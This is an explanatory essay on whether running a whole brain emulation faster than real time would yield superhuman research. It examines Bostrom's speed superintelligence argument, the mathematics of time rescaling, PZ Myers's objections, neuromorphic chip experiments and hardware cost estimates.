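# Would speeding up a simulated human brain produce superhuman research?

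## Why would anyone expect a faster brain to do superhuman research?

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model that reproduces one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence have argued that, if one existed, people could run it on faster hardware, and that a researcher emulated at thousands or millions of times normal speed would do centuries of work in days. The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His conclusion holds only if the hardware is fast enough and a shortage of thinking time is what limits research.

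"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation that isn't an emulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. The distinction matters because the speed argument assumes that the sped-up brain has a real researcher's abilities. Only a model that works through the same internal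 causes as the original gives us much reason to expect the original's competence on a problem nobody has posed before.

The field is a long way from that standard. For a minimal emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues require, among other things, a complete and verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, interacting chemical signalling systems, and full plasticity, the changes in connections by which a brain learns and forgets. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No existing model of any animal has all the necessary components, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which nonetheless puts a first human emulation within the next few decades. The main obstacle may be measurement rather than computing power. The Brighter Side of News'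 *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who argues that scientists cannot yet measure a living human brain completely or often enough to know what should go into the model.

### What a speed-up factor means

Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, and outside time is time on ordinary clocks. The speed-up factor, k, is the number of subjective seconds that pass for each outside second. At k = 1, both pass at the same rate. The table gives the conversion for three larger values of k.

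| Speed-up factor (k) | One outside second | One outside hour | An eight-hour working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 42 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years | 9.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 114 years | 913 years |

The largest brain simulations so far have run at k below 1. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* describes a 2022 model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, running on 14,012 graphics processors. Each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute, so k was about 0.015. Asimov Press gives a k of 1/120 for a 2024 run at Fudan University, which took about ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time. Neither was an emulation in the strict sense. The Fudan group inferred the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The case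 for k far above 1 starts instead from the fact that transistors are much faster than neurons.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom calls a mind of this kind a "speed superintelligence". Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*, follows Bostrom in defining it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The definition does not require better ideas, a larger memory or sounder judgement. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom says that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, he says, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

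These time conversions are fairly accurate. A book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds at k = 10,000. A four-hour afternoon would give 40,000 subjective hours, or 4.6 years, which is about the length of a doctorate, counting nights and weekends. At a million times, an eight-hour day would give eight million hours, or 913 years of continuous time. A full millennium would take about eight and three-quarter hours.

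How much work the emulation does in those 913 years depends on how much of the time it works. If it sleeps, rests and takes holidays in its own time, it gets 913 ordinary years of a research career. If it could somehow work every subjective hour, it would do about 4,000 years of work in the same day, at 2,000 hours to the year. Bostrom's "millennium" is close to the first figure and a cautious estimate for the second case. His teacup example in the same passage is less accurate. He writes that a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would watch a dropped teacup descend "over the course of several hours", but a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is about an hour and a quarter of subjective time.

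To get from 913 years of thinking to 913 years of results, one has to assume that output is proportional to thinking time. If a researcher produces r results per subjective year, the emulation must produce r × k × T results in T outside years, with r staying the same however large k becomes and however long the work has gone on. Bostrom (2009) came close to stating this premise in *Superintelligence*, a short essay published five years before his book of the same title. He called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. Even if he is right, his claim is about brains running at k = 1. After a thousandfold speedup, brain power can stop being the limiting factor because something else has become the slowest part of research.

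People disagree about whether r would stay constant even for ordinary science. Commenters argued about it at length under *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One of them, PhilGoetz, claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He had counted advances in four published lists but had not put the analysis online. Lists of famous discoveries are also a doubtful measure, because later science has more layers of work beneath the few results that become famous. He attributed the decline to a field having a fixed amount of attention per member and being unable to absorb most of what it produces. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, thought instead that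 researchers do the easy experiments first, and said that each of his own had been much harder than the last.

The two explanations have different consequences for a sped-up mind. If attention is the bottleneck, a faster researcher also reads faster, and a community of emulations all running at the same k would work like an ordinary scientific community, only faster, with the usual inefficiency but no more. If the easy problems run out, later subjective centuries yield less than earlier ones at any speed, and r falls as the work goes on.

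### Superhuman by rate or by reach

"Superhuman research" can mean two things, and people who disagree about emulations often have different meanings in mind. Research is superhuman by rate when human researchers could have produced the same results, only later. A competent thesis written in an afternoon is superhuman in this sense, even if its content is unremarkable. Research is superhuman by reach when no human researcher would have reached the results in any realistic time.

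*Superintelligence 5* summarises a chapter in which Bostrom makes a related distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A faster brain would be a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. But Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, so a fast emulation might reach the harder results indirectly, by designing a better mind. That route still depends on the premise about research output, since designing a better mind is itself a research problem.

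Enough speed can also look like reach, depending on the comparison. No single person can think about one problem for 913 years, but a field of a thousand people puts in 913 person-years in about eleven months. The emulation's working day would therefore exceed the field's year in reach only if one continuous mind gets further than a thousand people sharing the same number of hours. There are reasons to think it often would. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a group has to split its task into parts that can be done in parallel, and loses time to communication. Ten people looking for one fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas one person at ten times the speed will find it in a tenth of the time. But a group also brings different knowledge and approaches. The post suggests that a single fast mind could try varied approaches at different times, though an emulation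 of one scientist starts with that scientist's habits and blind spots.

A reader in the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* went further and suggested that quality superintelligence may just be speed, because a human with enough time can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that can perform any computation. The reader has a case about what is possible in principle. A calculation of a trillion steps would take a person almost 32,000 years at one step a second, and under twelve days at k = 1,000,000. But somebody has to supply the procedure, and the person following it need not understand what it does. Much of research consists of finding the procedure, and the equivalence doesn't help with that.

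Yorick Wilks (2019), a pioneer of natural-language processing, found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. He thought that recognising patterns depends on a large memory with efficient indexing and retrieval, and that engineers can always get raw speed from enough parallel hardware. His doubt counts against the idea that speed would extend a brain's reach, but does little against the idea that it would raise the rate of research, because a program can finish sooner without getting cleverer.

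### A plan that depends on the premise

In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, gave a ten-minute talk on how to make human uploads, which are emulations from scans of particular people, before 2040 if money were no object. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a written dialogue about the plan between Dalrymple, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a host who signs as jacobjacob. The host said that people who fear advanced AI usually hope either to slow it down or to increase the productivity of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Uploading seemed to him to offer a third option, which was to "simply" run the alignment researchers faster. He added that a mind of human origin might be easier to trust than an automated researcher built from a language model.

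The premise has to justify a large expense. In the dialogue, Dalrymple estimated the cost of the microscopes needed to scan a human central nervous system, which has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. The imaging method he had in mind first expands the tissue elevenfold in each dimension, to about 1.9 cubic metres. At the speed of present light-sheet microscopes, a ten-year scan would take about 600,000 of them at $200,000 each, or $120 billion before research and running costs. X-ray imaging at particle accelerators might reduce the equipment cost to $3 billion, but it can label few kinds of molecule, and Dalrymple gave about a 70% chance that proteins in the cell membranes would prove a blocker.

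Most of the dialogue concerns scanning. Whether faster researchers would solve the alignment problem came up mainly in the comments, where readers disagreed sharply. One thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, provided it has a solution. Another guessed that the same community would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and that everyone would die as a result. No value of k settles that disagreement, because researchers who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would only reach the wrong answer sooner by working faster.

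Other commenters asked whether the uploads could learn. They discussed a mathematics-olympiad gold medallist scanned at the door of the exam room and emulated without plasticity. The host's intuition was that the emulation would still do well. A commenter replied that the medallist had done most of the figuring-out during months of practice beforehand, and that an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that could not keep building new knowledge would write no groundbreaking papers in string theory. Dalrymple accepted the factual point. He wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even with plasticity solved, he did not think the plan would save the world, which was part of why he was not pursuing it. The objection seems strong against that particular kind of upload, because a researcher who cannot retain today's result cannot build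 on it, even with a subjective century to work in.

The premise is still used, though Dalrymple has lost interest in the plan. A later proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, uses a faster emulation of a person to prove that a greater intelligence can share the aims of a lesser one. It therefore assumes that extra speed counts as extra intelligence. Dalrymple has become much less worried about AI, though according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* he would still be near the front of the line for uploading.

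Besides doubting that an emulation can be built, critics raise three objections to the step from speed to research. The first is that a brain running at a thousand times normal speed would need a body and surroundings that keep pace with it, or it would spend most of its subjective life waiting for sensory input. The second, which *Superintelligence 6* records, comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who argues that slower processes, such as physical experiments, would soon limit progress. Amdahl's law expresses this limit exactly. The third is that thought has components, such as perception, reasoning and forgetting, and better research might require speeding up some far more than others.

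## Can a simulated brain run faster without disturbing how it thinks?

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter on the prospects for human-level AI, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that human physiology limits axons, the fibres along which neurons send their signals, to conducting at 75 metres per second or less. A mind in software, they argued, could think faster by moving to faster hardware. The biologist PZ Myers replied in a July 2012 blog post attacking brain uploading that nobody could speed up the computations without disrupting the interactions between the brain's parts.

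Myers thought the enthusiasts were imagining a dial that they could "turn up to 11". His objections came from neurophysiology. Signals fade over different distances in different axons. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, respond less with repeated use, and their response also depends on their recent activity. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on the exact timing of the signals that reach them. Some cells respond to the phase difference between rhythmic inputs, which is how far one lags behind the other. A cell that fires only when two signals arrive within a millisecond of each other would go wrong if only one signal sped up.

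### The argument in the comments

One of the first commenters under the post wrote that Myers had misunderstood simulation. The program includes the interactions between the parts, the commenter wrote, so they speed up along with everything else. Holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run as fast as the processor allows. Myers answered that the scanned brain would still have to interact with its environment. Unless somebody also built a vastly sped-up model of the whole universe, he wrote, the result would be a brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank.

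Another commenter defended Myers with a car engine analogy, arguing that a near-perfect simulation of a V-8, including its heat, bearings and oil, should blow up at 10,000 revolutions per minute because the simulated oil cannot keep the bearings lubricated at that rate. Someone replied that running a simulation ten times faster does not change the engine speed being simulated. An engine simulated at 1,000 revolutions per minute still turns 1,000 times in each simulated minute, so the oil has as long as ever to reach the bearings. Someone else compared this to playing a film at double speed. The commenter who had proposed the engine analogy agreed.

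Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, gave the fullest reply, which *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013) reprints. He said Myers seemed to have in mind a fast brain with real-time inputs. If the brain model and a virtual environment speed up by the same factor, the computer runs exactly the same programs and gets the same results sooner. Such a brain could not deal with the outside world in real time but could exchange text, audio and video files with slower minds.

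Myers still maintained that there was no simple slider for speed, because the system is non-linear and its parameters do not all scale in the same way. He conceded that one could set the time-scale of the simulation arbitrarily, but said that this would "mess up the inputs from outside", and that a human brain in total isolation would go insane. He is wrong about non-linearity but right about the inputs.

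### Why a uniform speed-up changes nothing inside

Let x stand for everything in the model that changes over time: the voltage of every neuron, the strength of every synapse, every chemical concentration. Let u(t) be the input from outside at time t, such as the signals from the eyes and ears. The model is then a rule F that gives the rate of change of x from its present state and the present input:

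dx/dt = F(x, u(t))

Now define a sped-up brain, y, whose state at outside time t is the state that the original would reach at time kt:

y(t) = x(kt)

Differentiating y brings out a factor of k, by the chain rule:

dy/dt = k × F(x(kt), u(kt)) = k × F(y, u(kt))

If every rate in the model goes up by a factor of k, and the input also arrives k times faster, the sped-up brain passes through the same states as the original in the same order. This also requires only that both start from the same state and that the equations allow just one future from each starting state.

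The derivation doesn't assume that F is linear, so F can include fatigue, thresholds, feedback and any other complication on Myers's list. For example, a synapse might need 800 milliseconds to recover and receive signals 50 milliseconds apart. At k = 1,000, it recovers in 0.8 milliseconds of outside time and the signals arrive 0.05 milliseconds apart. Recovery still takes sixteen signal intervals, so the synapse fatigues exactly as much as before.

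Axon delays need one more term, because the present rate of change then depends on a past state as well. If a signal takes a time d to arrive, the original obeys

dx/dt = F(x(t), x(t − d), u(t))

and the same substitution gives

dy/dt = k × F(y(t), y(t − d/k), u(kt))

When a simulated brain runs k times faster, a signal delay of d shrinks to d/k, and each cycle of a brain rhythm shrinks by the same factor. At 75 metres per second, a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 2 milliseconds, which is 8% of one cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm. At k = 1,000, the signal takes 2 microseconds and the cycle lasts 25 microseconds, so the lag is still 8% of a cycle. A cell that responds to phase differences would therefore respond in the same way.

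A digital computer advances the model in small steps, say a tenth of a millisecond of subjective time each, so one subjective second takes 10,000 steps. If the computer finishes them in a second, the speedup k is 1. If it finishes them in a millisecond, k is 1,000, but it calculates exactly the same numbers. Neuroscientists already rely on this when they run models slowly. One who commented under the post, and who agreed with Myers that the whole project is difficult, reported needing about a minute of computing to simulate 600 milliseconds of activity in a single simplified neuron, which is a k of 0.01. If changing the speed of a simulation disrupted the interactions between its parts, a hundredfold slowdown should have disrupted that neuron too.

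The condition on the inputs matters just as much as the equality of the rates. Suppose the brain speeds up and the input does not. Measured in subjective time, s = kt, the brain's equation becomes

dx/ds = F(x, u(s/k))

which is the original brain receiving an input stretched out k times. Its thoughts will match the original's only if the stretching makes no difference to it. That can happen when the input is constant, because a constant stretched in time is the same constant.

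A sensory deprivation tank comes close to a constant input, so the speed-up works perfectly in Myers's own example. The sped-up brain would go through the same states as the same person in a real tank. If that person would start to break down after two days, the emulation would do so after two subjective days, or just under three minutes of outside time at k = 1,000. Myers was right that this would be a disaster, but the isolation would cause it, and the same thing would happen at k = 1.

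### Hearing at the wrong speed

Ordinary input seems slow to a sped-up brain, so sounds seem lower in pitch. An emulation might hear through two microphones whose signals go straight into its model of the inner ear. At k = 2, it experiences each outside second as two seconds, so it hears a 440 Hz tone as 220 Hz, an octave lower.

| Ordinary sound | As heard at k = 2 | As heard at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
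| A 440 Hz tone | 220 Hz | 0.44 Hz |
| A 5,000 Hz tone | 2,500 Hz | 5 Hz |
| A word lasting half a second | 1 second | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| A delay of 0.29 milliseconds between the ears | 0.58 milliseconds | 0.29 seconds |

At k = 2, the effect in the last row does more damage than the drop in pitch. People judge the direction of a sound partly from the delay between its arrival at each ear. With ears 20 centimetres apart and sound travelling at 343 metres per second, a sound from directly to one side reaches the far ear about 0.58 milliseconds late, and a sound from 30 degrees off centre reaches it about 0.29 milliseconds late. The emulation would perceive these delays as twice as long, so it would place a voice at 30 degrees directly to its side. For a voice further to the side, the perceived delay would be longer than any real position could produce. The difference in loudness between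 the ears would still indicate the true direction, so the two cues would conflict.

A person might learn to live with that, since speech slowed and lowered by an octave is still speech. At k = 1,000, however, even a 5,000 Hz whistle would arrive at 5 Hz, below the lower limit of human hearing at around 20 Hz, leaving nothing to adapt to. The brain's output would shift upward instead, so a voice that the emulation produces at 200 Hz would leave the loudspeaker at 200,000 Hz, ten times the upper limit of human hearing.

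A better microphone can't fix this. At outside time t, the brain needs the input u(kt), so one second after the start, a brain at k = 1,000 needs input from the thousandth second, which the outside world has not reached. Only a recording or a simulated world can supply that input, which is why Shulman's audio files work. A ten-minute recording played a thousand times faster takes 0.6 seconds of outside time and sounds normal to the emulation, but someone has to finish making the recording first.

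### Circuits that run a thousand times faster than nerves

Engineers have tested a uniform speed-up on a small scale with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. In the BrainScaleS systems, part of whose development took place at Heidelberg University, the neurons are physical circuits whose voltages rise and fall as a nerve cell's would, only faster. Each follows a standard equation for a simplified neuron:

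C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V₀) + I

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ its resting value, C the membrane's capacity to hold charge, g the rate at which charge leaks out and I the current from the synapses. Dividing C by 1,000 and leaving everything else unchanged multiplies dV/dt by 1,000, so the factor k in the derivation is 1,000. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports a 10,000-fold speed-up for one BrainScaleS system. The system's successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs at about 1,000 times biological speed.

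Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, used BrainScaleS-2 to run a network based on the part of a bee's brain that finds the way home. The network tracks the way back to the nest by continuously adding up the bee's direction and speed. A processor on the same chip simulated the bee's body, senses and surroundings at the same accelerated rate. The virtual bee wandered at random for 50 milliseconds, equivalent to 50 seconds for a real bee, and then the network steered it home. Some neurons fired up to about 100,000 times a second, equivalent to 100 times a second in a living bee. The team ran 4,800 such flights in about half an hour, which would have taken more than eleven days in real time.

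If the simulated bee's body had flown at ordinary speed, and its sensors had reported that speed unchanged to the sped-up network, the network would have counted every metre a thousand times. A bee 50 metres from its nest would have steered as if it were 50 kilometres away, or as far away as its neurons could register before saturating.

Learning that depends on timing has also worked on this hardware, though Myers expected a speed-up to disrupt it. In *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) describe a network that learned to keep the paddle roughly under the ball in a simplified version of the video game Pong, which ran on the same chip. The learning rule changed each synapse according to the relative timing of the signals on either side of it, multiplied by a reward for good aim. *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*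 (2019) also reports learning on the chip at a thousandfold speed-up, and says this factor does not depend on network size.

The experiments show that the rescaling works in imperfect physical circuits as well as on paper. But these networks are tiny. The bee's chip had 32 neurons, and the team had to represent direction with four compass cells where insects have eight or nine. Nothing on the chip was an emulation in the strict sense, and it can't show whether a model of a human brain would think properly at any speed.

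They also support Myers's worry about inputs. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the large currents and small capacitors in BrainScaleS make its circuits too fast to interact with the environment in real time. When the Heidelberg group connected BrainScaleS-2 to a physical robot, they had to reduce the robot to little more than two motors moving a light sensor over a surface, because a heavier one would have responded too slowly for the network.

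### Where the result could fail

The derivation compares a fast model with the same model at k = 1, but compares neither with the living brain. If the researchers have measured a delay wrongly, the emulation will be wrong at every speed. For example, an error of 5 milliseconds in a 40 Hz rhythm shifts a signal by a fifth of a cycle, whether k is 1 or 1,000.

Myers gave good reasons to expect errors of this kind. He had prepared zebrafish brains for electron microscopy, and said that even tiny specimens degrade during the hundreds of milliseconds that chemical fixation takes. Very rapid freezing works better, but it preserves tissue excellently only to a depth of about five thousandths of a millimetre. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* replies that Myers had criticised only one of the eleven levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. Researchers could also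 work out what a piece of tissue does and model that, without recording every molecule, and Myers accepted in the comments that this approach would need less detail. But the model would still need the right time constants, such as how fast a synapse recovers. A scan of preserved tissue captures only a single moment, so researchers would have to infer these constants from the structure or measure them in living cells.

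Learning might compensate for some of the errors. In the Pong experiment, the circuits varied considerably in how easily they fired, and the network adapted by weakening the synapses that would have spoiled its aim. That is encouraging, though keeping a paddle under a ball is a task that tolerates some error. A small error that builds up over a subjective year is more worrying. At k = 1,000, that year would pass in under nine hours, but a one-day test at normal speed would probably be too short to reveal the error.

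Speed can introduce new errors when part of the system runs on a real clock. The commenter with the engine had seen this when helping to move an operating system to a faster computer. If software assumes that a disk will be ready after a certain number of ticks, and the ticks become shorter while the disk stays the same, the software can miss the disk's signal. An emulation could contain the same kind of fault. If the code for a hormone updates its level once every outside second, that might be adequate at k = 1, but at k = 1,000 the level would stay fixed for about 17 subjective minutes at a time. Fixed hardware delays also grow in subjective time. On the bee's chip, signals between neurons passed through a separate routing chip, and at a thousandfold speed-up each microsecond of routing took a millisecond of the bee's time.

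Mistakes in scaling random noise can be harder to notice. Many models of neurons include such noise, and random fluctuations accumulate with the square root of time, so a continuous circuit at k = 1,000 needs noise about 32 times stronger. Multiplying the noise by 1,000 along with everything else would swamp the signal. A digital simulation avoids this problem if it draws the same random numbers at each subjective step. However, if its developers try to gain speed by taking longer steps, they change F itself, and the guarantee no longer applies.

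The last way an emulation can fail is by leaving something out. Myers asked whether anyone really thought that a brain would work in complete isolation from physiology, endocrinology and sensation. In the notation above, hormones and the state of the body belong either in x, where the model calculates them, or in u, where something else has to supply them at k times the normal rate. If they are in neither, the emulation is defective even at normal speed.

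### What is left of the objection

Myers's main claim, that a faster clock would disrupt the brain's internal timing, is wrong. Every effect he listed belongs to F and speeds up with the rest. His claim about inputs is right, and the derivation depends on it. An emulation at k = 1,000 needs a body and surroundings that also run at k = 1,000, and people who talk about speeding up "the brain" usually leave these out. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* treats them as a minor addition, on the grounds that simulating an environment would take far less computing than simulating the mind inside it. That depends on what the mind needs from its environment, and a researcher may need much more than a simulated room.

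His remark about non-linearity is also correct for a different proposal, in which only some of the brain's functions are sped up. If reasoning runs ten times faster and memory runs at its original speed, no single k relates the new brain to the old one, so the substitution y(t) = x(kt) fails. The altered brain might think better or worse, but we could no longer infer its competence from the original's.

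## How fast could an emulated brain run?

Estimates of how fast an emulated human brain could run range from about 5 to a million times the speed of a biological one. Comparing the parts of a computer with those of a neuron gives a factor of 10,000 to a million. Counting the work present computers would have to do for each fraction of a millisecond simulated gives about 5, even on favourable assumptions. Actual simulations have run at 22.7 times biological speed for a tiny piece of cortex and about 0.015 times for a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain.

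### Comparing the parts

The economist Robin Hanson argues for a million-fold speedup in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. He first compares signal speeds. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. If signal delay limits an emulation's speed and the machine is the size of a brain, that ratio is the largest possible speedup k. A smaller machine could run proportionally faster.

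Hanson's second comparison is between the time a real neuron takes to react and the time a computer would take to work out whether it should fire. A real neuron usually needs at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. Hanson supposes that a program could compute one firing in 10,000 of these switching cycles, or 15 billionths of a second. Dividing 20 milliseconds by that gives a k of about 1.3 million. The 10,000 is an illustration, which he defends by pointing out that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles. He also assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

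The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives a more cautious version of the argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. It argues that even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement adds that this does not predict what fully simulating a real neuron would take. Its simplest example, a hard-wired circuit that records which neurons are firing and computes which will fire next, could not learn.

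Both arguments count only the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Operations that can run in parallel add no time, because the arguments allow as much circuitry as the job needs. This is a fair way to estimate what physics permits, but a poor guide to the speed of existing machines, in which a few thousand processing units must each simulate many of the brain's billions of neurons in turn and spend much of their time waiting for data.

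*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures delays on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the nearest shared memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. The post is about AI models, but these delays matter even more for simulated neurons, because each neuron needs little arithmetic and most of the work is moving data.

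### Counting the work in each step

If each step covers 100 microseconds of subjective time, as in the earlier example, a computer running the brain at k times normal speed has 100/k microseconds of outside time to finish it.

| Speed-up factor (k) | Outside time for one step | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
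| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 microseconds | 3 cm |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a GPU often used as a unit of computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be split across 12,500 to 37,500 of them just to store it. A reasonable middle figure is 20,000.

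The number of GPUs depends on memory, because a program has to store every synapse but can skip most of the arithmetic. Updating every synapse at every step would take 10 billion billion operations a second. An H100 does about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second, so this would need about 150,000 of them, far more than memory requires. (The H100's much higher advertised speeds apply to dense matrix multiplication, which a sparsely connected brain model hardly uses.) If neurons fire about three times a second, more than 99.9% of synapses receive no signal in any given step. The program can skip these idle synapses and calculate how far each one has recovered when its next signal arrives.

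The neurons themselves change constantly, so they need updating at every step. Dividing 86 billion neurons among 20,000 GPUs gives each GPU 4.3 million. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, a standard model that tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond. They also cite a view that two to five of these units, called compartments, are often enough to represent a neuron's cell body and branches. Five compartments at 700 operations each take 3,500 operations per millisecond, or 350 per 0.1-millisecond step. Updating 4.3 million neurons therefore takes 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 performs about 134 trillion operations a second at half precision, so each update takes 11 microseconds.

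At k = 5, each step lasts 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes 11 of those, which leaves 9 for delivering signals and updating the synapses that receive them. At k = 10, the step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. Ten times as many GPUs would cut the neuron updates to about one microsecond, at ten times the price, but the delay in sending messages between machines would then become the limit. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the whole human brain run on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. A message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop, which is longer than the 1-microsecond step at k = 100.

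The barrier at 100 is less strict than it seems, because signals in a real brain also take time to arrive. Feng and colleagues report that signals between processes in their model had an average delay of about 76 steps. A message that the receiving neuron doesn't need for 76 steps can travel while the processors do other work, and the team's software sends urgent messages first. Only the shortest delays, some of them a single step, force the processors to wait. Short delays occur mostly between neighbouring neurons, which a good layout can keep on the same chip.

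The calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that the GPUs run at their full rated speed. The LineShine run sustained 24.4 million billion operations a second on 18,432 machines, about 1% of their theoretical maximum. At 1% efficiency, the 11 microseconds would become about a millisecond, and k would fall to roughly 0.1. Simulations of detailed neurons should be more efficient, because they do more arithmetic for each item fetched from memory than LineShine's simple neurons, but probably not a hundred times more efficient. The emulation would also need more hardware to learn. If each synapse had to store twice as much data in order to change with experience, the memory and the number of GPUs would double.

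The answer depends most on how much detail a simulated neuron needs to be faithful. The simplest common model, leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up incoming current, lets some of it leak away and fires at a threshold. It needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. With neurons that simple, the 11 microseconds would shrink to about 0.1 microseconds, and communication would limit the speed from the start. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the necessary level of detail as an open question that only experiments can settle. A k of 5 is therefore best read as an optimistic figure for detailed neurons on present GPUs, uncertain by at least a factor of ten in each direction.

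If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 cost $40,000 an hour. That buys one hour of the emulation's thinking at k = 1, or five hours at k = 5, for $8,000 each. Even at k = 5, an hour of the emulation's thinking costs 40 times as much as an hour from a human researcher paid $200 an hour. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise nearly in proportion to its speed up to a "top cheap" speed, and more steeply beyond it. On these machines, the first few multiples of speed cost less than he expects, because the owner already needs all the GPUs for their memory. But the top cheap speed would be somewhere near 5 times human speed, far below a million times.

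### Measured speeds

The two speeds quoted earlier for the Fudan University model come from the same set of runs. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* reports that one simulated second takes 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fire about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds when they fire 15 times and 118.8 seconds when they fire 30 times. The simulation slows down as the firing rate rises because each firing sends messages to other processors.

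Even these speeds overstate how fast an emulation would run on the same hardware, because the model was simplified. It used integrate-and-fire neurons and left out signal delays and learning. It also used time steps of a full millisecond, and after one simulated second the voltages were already about 5% away from those produced by much finer steps. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would have required ten times as many steps. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, note that the model had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of the largest supercomputers, so a machine able to hold every synapse is roughly within reach. They expect learning and realistic branching neurons to push the requirements far beyond such machines again. The Fudan group itself wrote in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) that no existing technology could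 run a nearly complete human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

Simulations of small circuits have run faster. The usual test is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. According to *Constructive community race* (2025), the model's publication in 2014 set off a contest among hardware groups that cut both the running time and the energy per synaptic event about a hundredfold. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, reached k = 1 (real time) on SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small processors, when the best earlier efforts ran two or three times slower than real time. Ordinary server processors ran the model faster than real time in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), as did an experimental IBM computer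 in Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues' *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (2022). *neuroAIx-Framework* describes a run at k = 20 on a cluster of reprogrammable chips.

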